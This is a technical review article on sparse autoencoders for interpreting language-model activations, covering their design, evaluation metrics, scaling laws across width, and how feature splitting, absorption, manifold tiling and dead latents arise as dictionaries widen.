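# Feature splitting, feature absorption and dead latents as sparse autoencoders widen

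## Sparse autoencoders, their width and how they are scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few parts chosen from a long list. The larger network is usually a language model, which splits text into word-like pieces called tokens, turns them into vectors of numbers called activations, and uses those to predict the next token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how such models compute their outputs, use SAEs to find out which concepts a model represents at a given point in its computation. The parts on the list are the SAE's hidden units, or latents, and the number of latents is its width. A wider SAE can reconstruct the activations more accurately, but it also tends to split broad concepts into narrower ones, and more specific latents tend to fire in place of general ones. Without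 countermeasures, many of its latents never fire.

### Why researchers decompose activations

A single neuron in a language model can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it harder to study a model one neuron at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Knowing that such a neuron is active isn't enough to tell which of these concepts is present.

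A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a concept that the model represents, and under the hypothesis each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* orthogonal directions but many more nearly orthogonal ones, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed that networks use these nearly orthogonal directions. Because the directions overlap, a readout along one also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present. This interference stays small if features are rare, because few of them occur together.

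Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, consider two features that share a single dimension, one pointing left and the other right. When both are rare, a decoder with a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero, recovers each feature almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that features at exact right angles also produce them when the features' directions do not line up with the neurons.

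Bricken and colleagues tried to train models whose neurons each represent a single feature, even allowing only one neuron to fire at a time, but still got polysemantic neurons. They explain this with a toy case that has one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which determines the next token. The prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires for one feature and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. They concluded that it was better to leave the model unchanged and look for its features after training.

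### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE takes an activation vector *x* with *n* entries. Its encoder computes how strongly each of *M* latents fires, and its decoder adds up the latents' directions in those proportions:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Row *i* of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction of latent *i* and, together with a bias, decides when the latent fires. Column *i* of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The two directions can differ, so a latent may fire for one thing and write another. The activation rule σ sets most entries of *f* to zero. Training then minimises

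$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, *S* is a penalty on codes that are not sparse, and λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that older methods of dictionary learning search for the best sparse combination separately for every vector, which does not scale to modern language models. Bricken and colleagues preferred a one-pass encoder partly because a stronger search might find features that the model, itself built from simple layers, cannot extract from its own activations.

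SAE designs differ mainly in σ and *S*:

- **L1 penalty.** The original design uses a ReLU for σ and penalises the sum of all latent activations, because a plain count of active latents has zero gradient almost everywhere. The penalty also shrinks activations that ought to be large: with decoder directions of unit length, lowering a correct activation by δ saves λδ and costs only δ², so the optimum sits λ/2 too low.
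- **TopK.** Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep the *K* largest latents on each input and set the rest to zero. No sparsity penalty is then necessary.
- **BatchTopK.** Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the *K* × *B* largest activations across a batch of *B* inputs, so that some inputs get more latents than others; one of their SAEs used a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch.
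- **JumpReLU.** Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each latent a learned threshold, below which its activation becomes zero and above which it passes unchanged. They penalise the count of active latents directly and train the thresholds with an estimated gradient.

The unit length of the decoder directions matters for the L1 design. Without it, training could halve the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every decoder direction, without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents.

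### Width and expansion factor

The width of an SAE, or its dictionary size, is its number of latents, *M*. The expansion factor is *M*/*n*, where *n* is the dimension of the activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, the residual stream, which is the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, has 2,304 dimensions (*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, 2026). An SAE with 65,536 latents on those activations has an expansion factor of about 28, and its encoder and decoder matrices each hold about 151 million numbers. If 60 latents fire on a token, fewer than one in a thousand are active.

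SAE widths vary widely. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons with expansion factors from 1 to 256. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) includes SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with widths from 16,384 to about a million, or expansion factors from 7 to 455. Gao and colleagues went up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. They reasoned that a model with broad abilities must use very many features, and that a dictionary with too few latents cannot include them all. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so the right width cannot be determined in advance.

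Early papers use "feature" for both the SAE's units and the model's concepts. Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" only for the units. The distinction matters here because a latent may not match any feature.

### What the standard scores measure

Three scores recur in this literature. **L0** is the average number of latents active on one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. **Variance explained** compares the SAE's squared error with the error of always guessing the average activation:

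$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

**Loss recovered** tests the reconstruction inside the language model. Researchers replace the activations with the SAE's output, let the model carry on, and measure its next-token loss $H^*$. They compare it with the loss $H_{\text{orig}}$ of the untouched model and the loss $H_0$ after setting the activations to zero:

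$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

A value of 1 means performance matches that of the untouched model, and 0 means it is no better than under deletion. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a negative value means performance is worse than under deletion.

Loss recovered makes almost any reconstruction look good, because it compares the reconstruction with deleting the residual stream, which wrecks the model. Suppose the untouched model has a loss of 2.4, deletion raises it to 12.4, and the SAE's reconstruction gives 2.6. The score is 98%, though an increase of 0.2 can be a serious loss of ability. The 16-million-latent SAE that Gao and colleagues trained scored 98.2% on GPT-4, but using its reconstruction raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead use the plain increase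 in loss as their main measure, as do Lieberum and colleagues.

Accuracy and sparsity trade off against each other, and either is easy to achieve alone. An SAE whose latents never fire has an L0 of zero. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes principal component analysis as a baseline. This classical method rewrites a vector in as many components as it has dimensions, so it reconstructs perfectly but has an L0 of about the model's dimension. Researchers therefore train several SAEs of one width at different sparsity levels and plot accuracy against L0, which allows a fair comparison between two designs of equal width.

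Comparing SAEs by L0, variance explained and loss recovered does not work when their widths differ. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, an unlimited dictionary in which one latent fires per input. Such an SAE has a decoder direction for every direction that an activation vector can take. Each input fires only the latent that points exactly along its activation vector, with a strength equal to the vector's length. L0 is 1, variance explained is 100% and loss recovered is 1, but the dictionary is only a lookup table. The activations for "short" and "sugar" have separate latents with nothing in common, even if the model represents the fact that both words start with S.

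In this limit, all three scores can reach their best values while the dictionary explains nothing. No trained SAE comes near it, so it does not show that real wide dictionaries are bad. A milder version of the effect occurs at ordinary widths, because the choice of which latents fire itself carries information. When few latents are active, making the dictionary four times as wide lets that choice convey about two more bits per active latent. For this reason, Gao and colleagues say that comparing squared error across widths is not fair.

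Finding a better single score has proved hard. Bricken and colleagues tried using the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, but found that it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. They instead used several measures, including reading examples by hand. A year later, Lieberum and colleagues wrote that there was no consensus on a reliable measure of quality. Tests that go beyond reconstruction also have weaknesses. Shi and colleagues cite 2026 experiments in which SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

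### Probes and feature hierarchies

A more direct check uses a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a concept that people can label, such as whether a token starts with S. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, and the probe's direction can be used to estimate the feature's direction. A *k*-sparse probe uses only *k* neurons or latents. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) choose the *k* latents by first training a probe on all of them with an L1 penalty and keeping those with the largest weights. Karvonen and colleagues take the latents whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept. When a probe on one latent does as well as a probe on the full activations, that latent has captured the concept.

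In one Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seems to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S words it fires on, is 0.81 out of 1. Such checks work only for labeled concepts, a small part of what a language model represents, but they can reveal errors that reconstruction scores don't show.

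First letters also form a simple hierarchy with words. One feature is the parent of another if the second occurs only when the first does. The word "short" always starts with S, but so do other words, so "starts with S" is the parent and "short" is the child. Karvonen and colleagues give another example, with "mammal" as the parent and "pig" as the child.

The same example illustrates the main problems that can arise as a dictionary widens. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a wider SAE replace one broad latent in a narrow SAE, as when a latent for "starts with S" becomes separate latents for capital S and small s. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one carries its direction. The "starts with S" latent that Chanin and colleagues examined does not fire on "short", where a latent for that word supplies the S direction instead. A dead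 latent is one that has not fired over a long run of text, ten million tokens in Gao and colleagues' definition, so it does not contribute to reconstruction.

Of the three problems, only dead latents waste capacity that could have lowered the reconstruction error. An SAE can split or absorb features and still reconstruct its input extremely well, and the training loss has no term for whether a latent matches a feature. When Karvonen and colleagues widened SAEs from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss recovered generally rose, and a language model could generally predict more accurately when a latent would fire from a written description of it. However, absorption got worse in nearly every design. Widening an SAE lowers its training loss, but it is unclear whether it also makes the dictionary a better account of the features that the model represents.

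## How reconstruction improves as latents are added

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic measured how fast an SAE's reconstruction error falls as the SAE widens, OpenAI on GPT-4 and Anthropic on Claude 3 Sonnet. Both models are long out of date, but later work still builds on these measurements. Both laboratories found that the error, or the part of it that can be removed, approximately follows a power law. Each doubling of a resource such as width or compute cuts it by about the same proportion.

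### Scaling laws for GPT-4 and Claude

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They varied the width *M* and the number of active latents *K*, and trained each SAE until its error stopped improving. They measured the error as one minus the variance explained. The formula that fitted best was

$$L(M,K) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\ln K \,-\, 0.017\ln M \,-\, 0.042\,\ln K\,\ln M} \;+\; e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\ln K}$$

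The first term shrinks as the SAE widens. The second does not depend on width at all, so it acts as a floor. With 50 active latents the formula reduces to

$$L(M, 50) \approx 1.68\,M^{-0.18} + 0.19$$

Ten times as many latents cut the first term by about a third. The total error falls more slowly, from 0.39 at 131,072 latents to 0.33 at about a million and 0.27 at 16 million. If the formula held at every width, no dictionary could explain more than about 81% of the variance with 50 active latents. Allowing more active latents lowers the error floor slightly and makes the first term fall faster with width, with an exponent of 0.22 at *K* = 128 instead of 0.18. The formula applies only while *K* is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as *K* approaches the dimension of the activations.

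Lower reconstruction error also improves the language model's predictions when it runs on the reconstruction. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and varied only the width, the increase in next-token loss followed a clean power law in the reconstruction error. However, a larger language model needed a wider SAE to reach the same reconstruction error, and the error also fell more slowly with width.

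Wider SAEs also need more training data. On GPT-4, the number of tokens to convergence grew roughly as $M^{0.65}$, so ten times the latents needed about 4.5 times the tokens. Each token also takes about ten times as much compute, so the whole run takes about 45 times as much. OpenAI did not have enough compute to train its 16-million-latent SAE to convergence, so the figure of 0.27 above is a prediction from the formula, not a measurement.

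A second kind of scaling law gives the lowest loss achievable with a fixed amount of compute, whether or not training has converged. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They varied the number of latents and training steps, whose product largely determines the compute used. The lowest achievable loss fell approximately as a power of compute. The best numbers of latents and steps also grew as powers of compute, with the number of latents growing somewhat faster.

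Anthropic used these trends to plan the largest of its three SAEs, which had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. All three averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token and explained at least 65% of the variance. The numbers in the Claude and GPT-4 scaling laws cannot be compared directly, because the Claude loss includes the L1 penalty and Anthropic left the units off some of its plots.

Gao and colleagues also found that error follows a power law in compute, but they considered minimizing error for a given amount of compute arguably unprincipled for SAEs. Loss is a reasonable target for a language model, which is useful for its predictions, but an SAE is useful for its latents, so its error is not a fair basis for comparing widths.

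### Which concepts get a latent

Templeton and colleagues also checked which concepts the added latents represented. They gave Claude a short prompt naming a concept, such as a physicist, and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of each latent from text that activated it, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept.

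Wider SAEs covered more concepts, but even the widest left many out. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, yet the 34-million-latent SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. Some latents in the wider SAEs represented concepts that a narrower SAE had missed altogether. For example, the two larger SAEs had a group of latents about earthquakes, and the smallest had no counterpart in the same region.

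Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it occurred in text. Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in data similar to the SAEs' training data. In all three SAEs, the chance that a concept had its own latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those still firing). The largest SAE had only about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was a little under once in 12 million tokens. When they rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a latent nearly coincided for the three SAEs.

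Templeton and colleagues speculate that Zipf's law could be the explanation. Under this law, the *i*-th most common item in a collection occurs at a rate proportional to 1/*i*. If an SAE with *M* live latents covers the *M* most common concepts, the rarest of them occurs at a rate proportional to 1/*M*.

The evidence has some weaknesses. A search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal. The SAEs were trained on text similar to Claude's training data, so it is unclear whether a rare concept lacks a latent because it was too rare in the SAE's training data or in Claude's. A concept without its own latent may also still be present in the reconstruction. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

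Even so, the trend is discouraging for anyone who wants a complete dictionary. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live latents. If learning each concept also takes a fixed number of examples, the training data has to grow in proportion to the number of latents, so ten times the latents would need a hundred times the compute. That is more than the factor of 45 on GPT-4. But Gao and colleagues expected the GPT-4 trend to break eventually, because if data kept growing more slowly than width, the number of tokens each latent learns from would approach zero.

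In July 2024, Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic raised a related worry under the name "dark matter". A model may have so many very rare features that SAEs of any practical width would miss most of them. If so, the problem is only one of scale, and each added latent still captures something new. A worse possibility, considered in a later analysis, is that most of the added latents go to features the SAE has already captured.

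### Dividing latents among features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat the training of an SAE as a problem of allocation. They adapted a model that Ari Brill had proposed for the scaling of neural networks in general. It assumes that each latent fires for only one feature and that different features occupy subspaces at right angles to each other. The loss on an input is then the sum of the losses on the features present in it. If feature *i* occurs on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs and receives $m_i$ latents, the best SAE of width *M* solves

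$$\min_{m_1, m_2, \dots} \; \sum_i p_i\, L_i(m_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i m_i = M$$

where $L_i(m_i)$ is the lowest loss on feature *i* that $m_i$ latents can achieve. Real SAEs violate the first assumption through absorption and the second through superposition, which Michaud and colleagues accept to keep the problem solvable.

The simplest features are discrete, either present at a fixed strength or absent. When a discrete feature is present but has no latent, it adds 1 to the loss because the SAE fails to reconstruct it. With one latent it adds only the sparsity penalty λ, and more latents don't help. Giving feature *i* its first latent therefore lowers the expected loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, so the best SAE with *M* latents gives one to each of the *M* most frequent features. This agrees with what Templeton and colleagues found for cities and chemical elements.

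A power law in the loss follows if the frequencies themselves follow one, $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ with α above zero. The features without a latent then contribute

$$\sum_{i>M} i^{-(1+\alpha)} \;\approx\; \int_M^\infty i^{-(1+\alpha)}\,di \;=\; \frac{M^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

Apart from the sparsity penalty, which remains at any width, the loss falls as $M^{-\alpha}$, where $M$ is the number of latents. The SAE learns as many features as it has latents.

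### Curved features and wasted latents

Some features vary in more than one dimension. The day of the week, for example, could correspond to a position on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Smooth shapes such as circles and spheres are called manifolds. A few latents can reconstruct a circle, but Michaud and colleagues found that SAEs with an L1 penalty kept lowering their loss by covering the circle with more latents, each of which fired on a shorter arc. The loss levelled off only after dozens of latents. This tiling, as they call it, lowers the loss without revealing any new feature.

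To see what tiling does to a whole dictionary, suppose that the loss on every feature falls as $m_i^{-\beta}$, so that a small β means that extra latents bring slow but lasting gains. At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another gains nothing, so the marginal saving $\beta\, p_i\, m_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ is the same for every feature. Solving for $m_i$ gives

$$m_i = \kappa\, i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

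where κ is the number of latents on the most frequent feature. The last feature that the SAE finds is the one whose share has dropped to a single latent, so the number of features found is $D = \kappa^{1/\gamma}$. What happens next depends on whether β is larger or smaller than α:

- **β above α.** Here γ is below 1, and the shares decline so slowly that most latents go to the many less frequent features. Adding up the shares gives a total proportional to *D*. The number of features found therefore grows in proportion to *M*, and the loss falls as $M^{-\alpha}$, as with discrete features.
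- **β below α.** Here γ is above 1, and the sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ converges. The most frequent feature then takes a fixed share of all latents, however wide the SAE becomes, so κ is proportional to *M*. It follows that *D* grows only as $M^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss falls as $M^{-\beta}$.

When α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the number of features found grows as $M^{1.1/1.5} = M^{0.73}$, so an SAE with ten times the latents finds about 5.4 times as many features, and one with a hundred times the latents finds about 29 times as many. In a very wide SAE, the most frequent feature takes about 30% of the latents. Ten times the latents lower the loss by only 21%, compared with 68% if every feature were discrete. The loss still follows a power law, so a scaling plot would not show that most of the new latents were redundant.

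A single curved feature can take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with α = 0.5 in which the most frequent feature was a manifold and the rest were discrete. When β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents all tiled the manifold. A calculation with β = 0.1 gives nearly the same result. With about 97 million latents on the manifold, adding one more lowers the loss by $0.1 \times (9.7\times10^7)^{-1.1}$, or about $1.6\times10^{-10}$. Representing a discrete feature with a frequency of $i^{-1.5}$ lowers the loss by less than that once *i* exceeds about 3.3 million.

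### Why real SAEs may escape this

Whether this happens in practice depends on α and β, and nobody has measured either directly. Further experiments by Michaud and colleagues on artificial manifolds give the best reason to doubt it. When the data lay on hollow spheres in the higher dimensions they tested, tiling continued to reduce the loss up to at least 10,000 latents, and β was only about 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. But a feature in a real model usually varies in strength as well as position, so its activations fill a thick shell instead of a thin surface. On shells, the loss of both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. If real features resemble the shells, β is effectively very large and tiling stops early.

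Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of tiling in the Gemma Scope SAEs. If many latents tiled one manifold, their decoder directions would be almost parallel to those of their neighbours. Few latents in the SAEs from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B had such a neighbour, though some of these SAEs contained between 10 and 100 that did. In the SAE that they examined closely, those neighbours were all dead, so they were not tiling anything. SAEs on the vision model Inception-v1 had many more near-parallel pairs, but those could be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage.

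Michaud and colleagues' estimates of α are less secure. They sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire and found that frequency falls with rank as a power of −0.74 in one and −0.57 in the other. They take this to mean that α is between about 0.5 and 0.7, which is large enough to cause a problem. However, their model defines the power as −(1+α), so a value of −0.74 gives an α of −0.26. A negative α is below any positive β, so these SAEs would avoid the problem. Neither interpretation is well supported, because the fit covers only ranks from 100 to 10,000, and splitting, absorption and tiling would all change how often latents fire. A second estimate, based on the scaling laws of language models, gives an α of 0.07 or 0.34. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether the problem occurs in practice.

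### Differences between layers

The GPT-4 law describes a single layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) measured how scaling changes with depth, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs that cover all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 of Gemma 2 9B. Most layers have SAEs of only two widths, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the smaller model and 16,000 and 128,000 for the larger. Two widths are enough to estimate a slope but not a floor. Three layers in each model have up to seven widths, so Zaher and colleagues could fit both for those layers.

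With 50 active latents, the exponent was high at the input, fell to a low in the middle layers, and rose to a peak about five-sixths of the way through. At that depth it came within about 0.03 of GPT-4's 0.18. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the GPT-4 figure comes from a formula with a floor and the Gemma figure from a fit without one. Leaving out a floor makes the slope look shallower:

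$$\text{observed slope} = \text{exponent} \times \frac{\text{error above the floor}}{\text{total error}}$$

Between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, the GPT-4 formula itself has an average slope of only about 0.10. For the three Gemma 2 2B layers with autoencoders of many widths, adding a floor to the fit raised the exponents from 0.12–0.23 to 0.38–0.40.

Zaher and colleagues then compared the exponents with the shape of the activations at each layer, using two main measures. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary locally, and was roughly 15 to 26 at the six layers with many widths. Curvature is how far the activations bend away from a flat surface. Both measures describe all the activations at a layer together, whereas Michaud and colleagues considered the shapes of single features.

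Curvature was the best single predictor of the exponent fitted without a floor, accounting for 98% of its variation across layers in the smaller model and 93% in the larger. Intrinsic dimension accounted for 88% and 81%. Both change with depth, so depth might have explained the result. To test this, Zaher and colleagues held out blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted their exponents from the remaining layers. Dimension and curvature together accounted for 83% of the variation in the smaller model and 96% in the larger. The best formula based on depth alone accounted for 18% in the larger model and was less accurate than predicting the average in the smaller.

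Dimension and curvature rise and fall together in Gemma, so Zaher and colleagues used artificial data to separate their effects. They built 150 manifolds in a 128-dimensional space, varying dimension and curvature independently, and trained TopK SAEs on them with 32 active latents and widths from 256 to 4,096. The table shows the share of variation that each property explained across the curved manifolds of seven or more dimensions.

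| | Intrinsic dimension alone | Curvature alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast error falls with width | 82% | 9% | 90% |
| Error left at the largest width | 23% | 51% | 76% |

So intrinsic dimension mainly determines how fast error falls as latents are added, while curvature has more influence on how much error remains. The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly, with an error below 0.00002. Curvature predicts the Gemma exponents so well because it raises the error floor, which flattens the observed slope.

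The proposed explanation is that any *K* active latents can produce only points in a flat region of at most *K* dimensions, while a curved surface bends out of that region. A surface of dimension *d* can bend in up to *d*(*d*+1)/2 further directions, so a sparse code can follow it fully only if *K* is at least *d* + *d*(*d*+1)/2. This minimum is 27 for *d* = 6, within the 32 active latents allowed, and 35 for *d* = 7, so the table starts there. It is 135 for *d* = 15, well above the 50 active latents in the Gemma comparison. If this explanation is right, allowing more active latents would lower the error floor, but widening the dictionary would not.

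Gao and colleagues had suggested a different cause for their floor, that part of each activation is unstructured noise. They trained SAEs on random noise and got an exponent of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on activations from GPT-2 small. The two explanations are compatible. Random noise is flat but varies in every available dimension, so Zaher and colleagues regard it as the extreme case of high intrinsic dimension.

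The evidence for a curvature floor in real models is still limited. At the six Gemma layers where Zaher and colleagues could fit a floor, it was higher where dimension and curvature were higher, but six layers are too few to determine which of the two is responsible. The wide Gemma Scope SAEs may also be undertrained. Those with a million latents were trained on 16 billion tokens, about a quarter of the number needed for convergence under the GPT-4 trend, and an undertrained wide SAE can appear to have reached a floor. Measuring how much of the remaining error a wider dictionary would remove requires SAEs of many widths, all trained to convergence on the same layer.

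## How broad latents split into narrower ones

Some of the latents that a wider SAE adds come from feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one. Bricken and colleagues discovered and named this effect when they compared SAEs of several widths trained on the same small language model.

### One latent at three widths

One clear example involves base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 512 latents had one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, which together covered about the same tokens, and the SAE with 16,384 latents had many more.

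Of the three latents, one fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. Both raise the probability of nearly the same next tokens, but the digit latent raises the probability of digits much less. This is probably because the tokenizer would usually merge two digits in a row into a single token, so a one-digit token rarely comes before another digit. The third latent had no obvious rule until Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Its strongest examples contained stretches that decode to plain text and those of the other two did not, a distinction nobody had been looking for.

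Latents for common words split in the same way. The 512-latent SAE had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose that promoted general continuations such as "denominator" and "remainder". The 16,384-latent SAE had one latent for "the" in machine learning text that promoted "dataset" and "classifier", and another for "the" in abstract algebra and topology that promoted "quotient" and "subgroup". An even wider SAE had more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context.

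Bricken and colleagues linked latents across SAEs of different widths when their activations were similar enough, and found that latents could merge as well as split from one width to the next. The links therefore do not form a tree, because a narrow latent in a wide SAE may connect to several broad latents in a narrower one.

### Real features or combinations

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal list of features, which an SAE of unlimited width would return. Many of these features affect the model's output in similar ways, so the model stores them in nearly the same direction. A small SAE has too few latents to separate them, so it merges them into one. On this account, the narrow latents are closer to the model's real features, and a small SAE gives a usable summary of them. The exact choice of width would then matter less than it seems.

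Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argued that the narrow latents are combinations of more basic features, and that SAEs learn these combinations because of the sparsity penalty. For example, a model might have two common features that often occur together and a third that is rare. An SAE with three latents could give one to each feature, but two latents would then fire whenever the common features occur together. It could instead use one latent for each common feature occurring alone and a third for the pair, so that only one latent ever fires for them. The rare feature would then have no latent, and the reconstruction would be worse whenever it occurred. This arrangement still has the lower loss if the third feature is rare enough and the penalty is strong enough.

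Adding a fourth latent does not guarantee that the rare feature gets one. If the two common features occur together in varying proportions, the SAE may use the new latent for a different mixture of them. On this composition account, the model has one feature for "the" and another for mathematical prose, and a wider SAE adds latents for increasingly specific combinations, such as "the" in a text on topology. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) followed up this argument and reports finding such combinations in experiments on artificial data.

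Both accounts predict that split latents will have similar decoder directions. Under merging, the directions are similar because the features have similar effects. Under composition, they are similar because the combinations share a part. So the clusters that Bricken and colleagues observed are compatible with either account.

The best argument for merging is that it can improve the model's predictions. If the model represented "the" and physics separately, their effects on next-token scores would just be added together. With a dedicated direction for "the" in physics, the model can predict more sharply which nouns come next. Bricken and colleagues believed this partly explained the many "the" latents, though they accepted that the L1 penalty might also be pushing SAEs too far towards combinations. The argument is strongest for the one-layer model they studied, where the layer's output feeds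 directly into the next-token scores. In a deeper model, later layers can combine separate features.

Till proposed two ways to tell the accounts apart. The first is to check whether directions combine additively. If composition is right, the direction for "the" in mathematical prose should be roughly a weighted sum of the directions for "the" and for mathematical prose. The second is to train an SAE with an extra penalty on similar decoder directions. If the real features are nearly orthogonal, the penalty should make reconstruction only slightly worse and free some latents for features that the ordinary SAE missed. Reconstruction should get much worse if the real features are tightly clustered.

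A reader of Till's post tried the extra penalty on an SAE with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, and L0 rose from about 17 to 18. The small changes favour composition, but they come from a single quick run, which did not establish whether any missing features had appeared.

### Why a sparse code favours combinations

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, reduced the question to two yes/no features, A and B, with directions $v_A$ and $v_B$. An activation vector is then 0, $v_A$, $v_B$ or $v_A + v_B$. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shares of inputs that contain each feature, and $p_{AB}$ the share that contain both. An SAE can represent these inputs perfectly in two ways:

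- **Separate code.** One latent fires for A and another for B, and both fire when the features occur together.
- **Split code.** One latent fires for A without B, one for B without A, and one for both together. Only one of the three can fire at a time, and the third has the decoder direction $v_A + v_B$.

The average number of active latents is

$$L_0^{\text{separate}} = p_A + p_B$$

$$L_0^{\text{split}} = (p_A - p_{AB}) + (p_B - p_{AB}) + p_{AB} = p_A + p_B - p_{AB}$$

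The split code therefore has a lower L0 if A and B ever occur together. It also has a lower L1 penalty. If $v_A$ and $v_B$ are orthogonal and every decoder direction has length 1, the separate code represents the pair with two activations of 1, for a total of 2, while the split code uses one activation of √2, or about 1.41.

Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed judging the codes by description length instead, meaning the number of bits needed to communicate which latents are active. They count the bits for each latent separately, because they hold that people should be able to understand each latent without reference to the others. A latent that is active on a share *p* of inputs costs on average

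$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per input. The separate code costs $H(p_A) + H(p_B)$, and the split code costs $H(p_A - p_{AB}) + H(p_B - p_{AB}) + H(p_{AB})$. The table gives the results when each feature occurs on 10% of inputs.

| Inputs with both features | Correlation | L0, separate | L0, split | Bits, separate | Bits, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
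| 2.5% | 0.17 | 0.200 | 0.175 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| 5% | 0.44 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

Splitting lowers L0 in every row, but it reduces description length only when the features occur together at least about two and a half times as often as they would by chance.

When A and B are independent, splitting cannot shorten the description. The split and separate codes carry the same information, and the separate code already uses the minimum number of bits needed. The split code's three latents are partly redundant, because when one is active the other two must be inactive, so adding up the bits for each latent separately counts some information more than once.

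The same saving in L0 explains feature composition on a larger scale. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and two fire on a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination, so only one fires. L0 falls from 2 to 1, but no latent stands for "blue" alone. With ten colours and ten shapes, the combinations would take 100 latents instead of 20, so only a wide dictionary has room for them.

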